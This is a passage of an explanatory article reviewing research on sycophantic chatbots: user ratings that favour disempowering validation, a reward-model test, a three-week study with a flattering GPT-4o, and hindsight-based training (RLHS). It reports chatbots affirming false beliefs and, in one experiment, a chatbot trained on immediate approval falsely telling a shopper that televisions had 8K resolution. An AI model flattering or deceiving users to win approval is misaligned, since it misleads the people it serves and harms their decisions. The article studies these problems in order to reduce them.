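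To find out whether users approved, the team examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, and across subjects.

These users weren't choosing between two responses, so nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful one. They may have liked the chatbot's patience or writing and put up with the validation. Meta found that its users tended to press thumbs up while saying thank you at the end of a conversation, and people may do that more often after talking about a breakup than after fixing a spreadsheet. The consistency across subjects makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

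The team also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. Even so, the contrast suggests that timing matters a lot, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they handed their decisions to the chatbot, and below-average ratings once they had seen the decisions go wrong.

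Waiting improves a user's judgment of a conversation only if she finds out what went wrong. Users who had visibly adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Most of them showed no regret and went on believing what the chatbot had confirmed, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would also favour the disempowering replies that users seemed to prefer. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to elicit such replies from a chatbot and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each. The team applied best-of-N, the method Shapira and colleagues had used, with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Increasing N barely changed the share of disempowering responses.

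The reward model did not simply reproduce what users liked, so training on it should not make Claude much more disempowering. But it didn't discourage disempowering responses either, even though its developers had trained it for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The conversations were artificial, and the model that graded the responses sometimes graded nearly identical ones differently, which could hide a small effect.

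### Three weeks of affirmation

Even a user who thinks carefully about each response would miss some harms. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 people in the United States and assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it four times a week for three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

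The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot in their experiments, so this comparison shows more clearly what affirmation itself does.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends or family.

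The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points. Differences in this gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

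A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had planned social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. General emotional well-being did not differ between the groups. But if the effect is real, a rater could hardly have noticed the harm, because it appeared in how people felt about their friends and did not require any response to contain a mistake or bad advice.

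The experiment also gives a first indication of whether people tire of affirmation. Over the three weeks, participants found the sycophantic conversations more helpful than the neutral ones and felt increasingly understood. But the researchers paid them for taking part and added a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so their attendance doesn't show whether they would have come back unpaid.

In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. So here too, a developer who asks people which chatbot they want to keep talking to will reward affirmation, while one who asks which gave better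 advice might not.

### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to let people judge a response after seeing its consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a version of RLHF that does this with simulated outcomes.

They start from the difference between foresight and hindsight. Somebody who rates a conversation as it ends has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. The researchers replace the rater's prediction with an outcome from a separate "world model", which is a language model that simulates what happens next. In their main experiment, the training works like this:

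1. A chatbot that can see the details of three products answers questions from a simulated shopper who can't see them.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or none.
3. The world model reveals the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper needed.
4. A simulated judge compares two such episodes, including their results, and picks the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

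For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgments made before the result was known. They also scored how much each purchase benefited the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scored 0.8. These are the averages for a small Llama model:

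| When the judge chose | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by a much smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate judgments got almost perfect satisfaction ratings, but its shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. One shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. That chatbot said two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

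Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try chatbots trained both ways. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate judgments and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

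This experiment included a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on approval, which most research on ratings lacks. The two chatbots differed greatly on that measure, though people could hardly tell them apart on the spot. The setting was artificial because the researchers told participants what they needed and prepared the chatbots' answers in advance.

It is also less clearly about the future than the word "hindsight" suggests, because the television's resolution was already a fact when the chatbot lied about it. A contractor with the product details could have marked the answer down at once, as with the shortened passages in Wen's experiment. Hindsight is essential only when the relevant facts don't yet exist at the time of the rating.

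For those cases, everything depends on the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that a world model can be wrong and still help, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then gains nothing by painting a rosy picture. The small world model's results support this. They also prove that the judge's view gets closer to the full truth the further ahead she can see. If r is the range of possible rewards at each step and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, then looking N steps ahead leaves an error, in the comparison of two chatbots, of at most

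γ^(N+1) · r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. Looking 10 steps ahead leaves an error of up to 3.1, and looking 50 steps ahead leaves less than 0.05.

A family quarrel may unfold over many steps, while a television reveals its resolution in one. A simulation of the quarrel is also harder to keep independent of the chatbot. The television is the same whatever the chatbot says about it, so the researchers can leave the conversation out of the world model's instructions. To simulate the brother's reaction, the world model would have to read the message the chatbot wrote. If it overestimates how much sympathetic prose would move him, the chatbot could learn to write for the simulated brother instead of the real one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

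### Well-being as a target

Companies could also collect real outcomes instead of simulating them. When OpenAI announced the withdrawal of the flattering update in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that.

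Measuring long-term satisfaction would expose the misleading television advice, because the buyer finds out that it was misleading. It might not expose the false beliefs that Claude's users kept, or the affirmation that people still liked after three weeks. The same post promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, and Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that many would use it to choose affirmation.

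Anderson and colleagues want developers to aim for well-being itself, meaning how well a conversation supports a person's functioning and life over the longer run. They would leave the default training as it is and add a separate, optional mode for personal matters. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether an unresponsive love interest no longer likes them. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair answer each time, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

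They describe three signals that developers could train on, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Score each response for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.
- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
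- Follow users over time and favour the conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

The obvious objection is that real outcomes are scarce. Suppose a user has 40 conversations in a month, each with six replies, and then answers one question about how her life is going. That answer is the only measure of all 240 replies, and it also depends on her job, her health and the weather. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues concede that training tends to drift towards whatever signal is plentiful.

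Scarcity matters much less when a company is choosing between finished versions of a chatbot. By the usual statistical formula, about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. OpenAI could therefore ask a small sample of volunteers how they were doing a month later and use the answers to decide which version to release, even if it could never use them to train the chatbot reply by reply. The volunteers might differ from other users, and some people would find the questions intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy concern and suggest collecting as little data as possible, only from people who agree.

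Return rates are a tempting substitute because they are plentiful, but they don't measure how much a user benefits. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, they have one advantage over session length, because the forward-looking part of the user decides whether to visit. That decision reveals only whether the expected benefit is above zero. The user in the table returns in all four cases, whether her benefit is 8 or 0.1. If she opens the app out of habit, a return visit reveals even less.

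Another objection is that training for well-being is paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what counts as living well. If the woman wants to tell her brother off and the chatbot steers her towards making peace, the developer's idea of a good family may have overridden hers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues would also count that as a risk of disempowerment, since they argue that a chatbot can disempower a user by replacing her values with its own, even with good intentions.

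Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the chatbot's role. It could be a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why, based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user should be free to overrule it. The researchers admit that default settings and labels would still influence people.

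Making the mode optional addresses much of the concern about paternalism, but the people most drawn to affirmation may be the least likely to ask for a coach. Anyone who never turns the mode on would still be using a chatbot trained on immediate approval.
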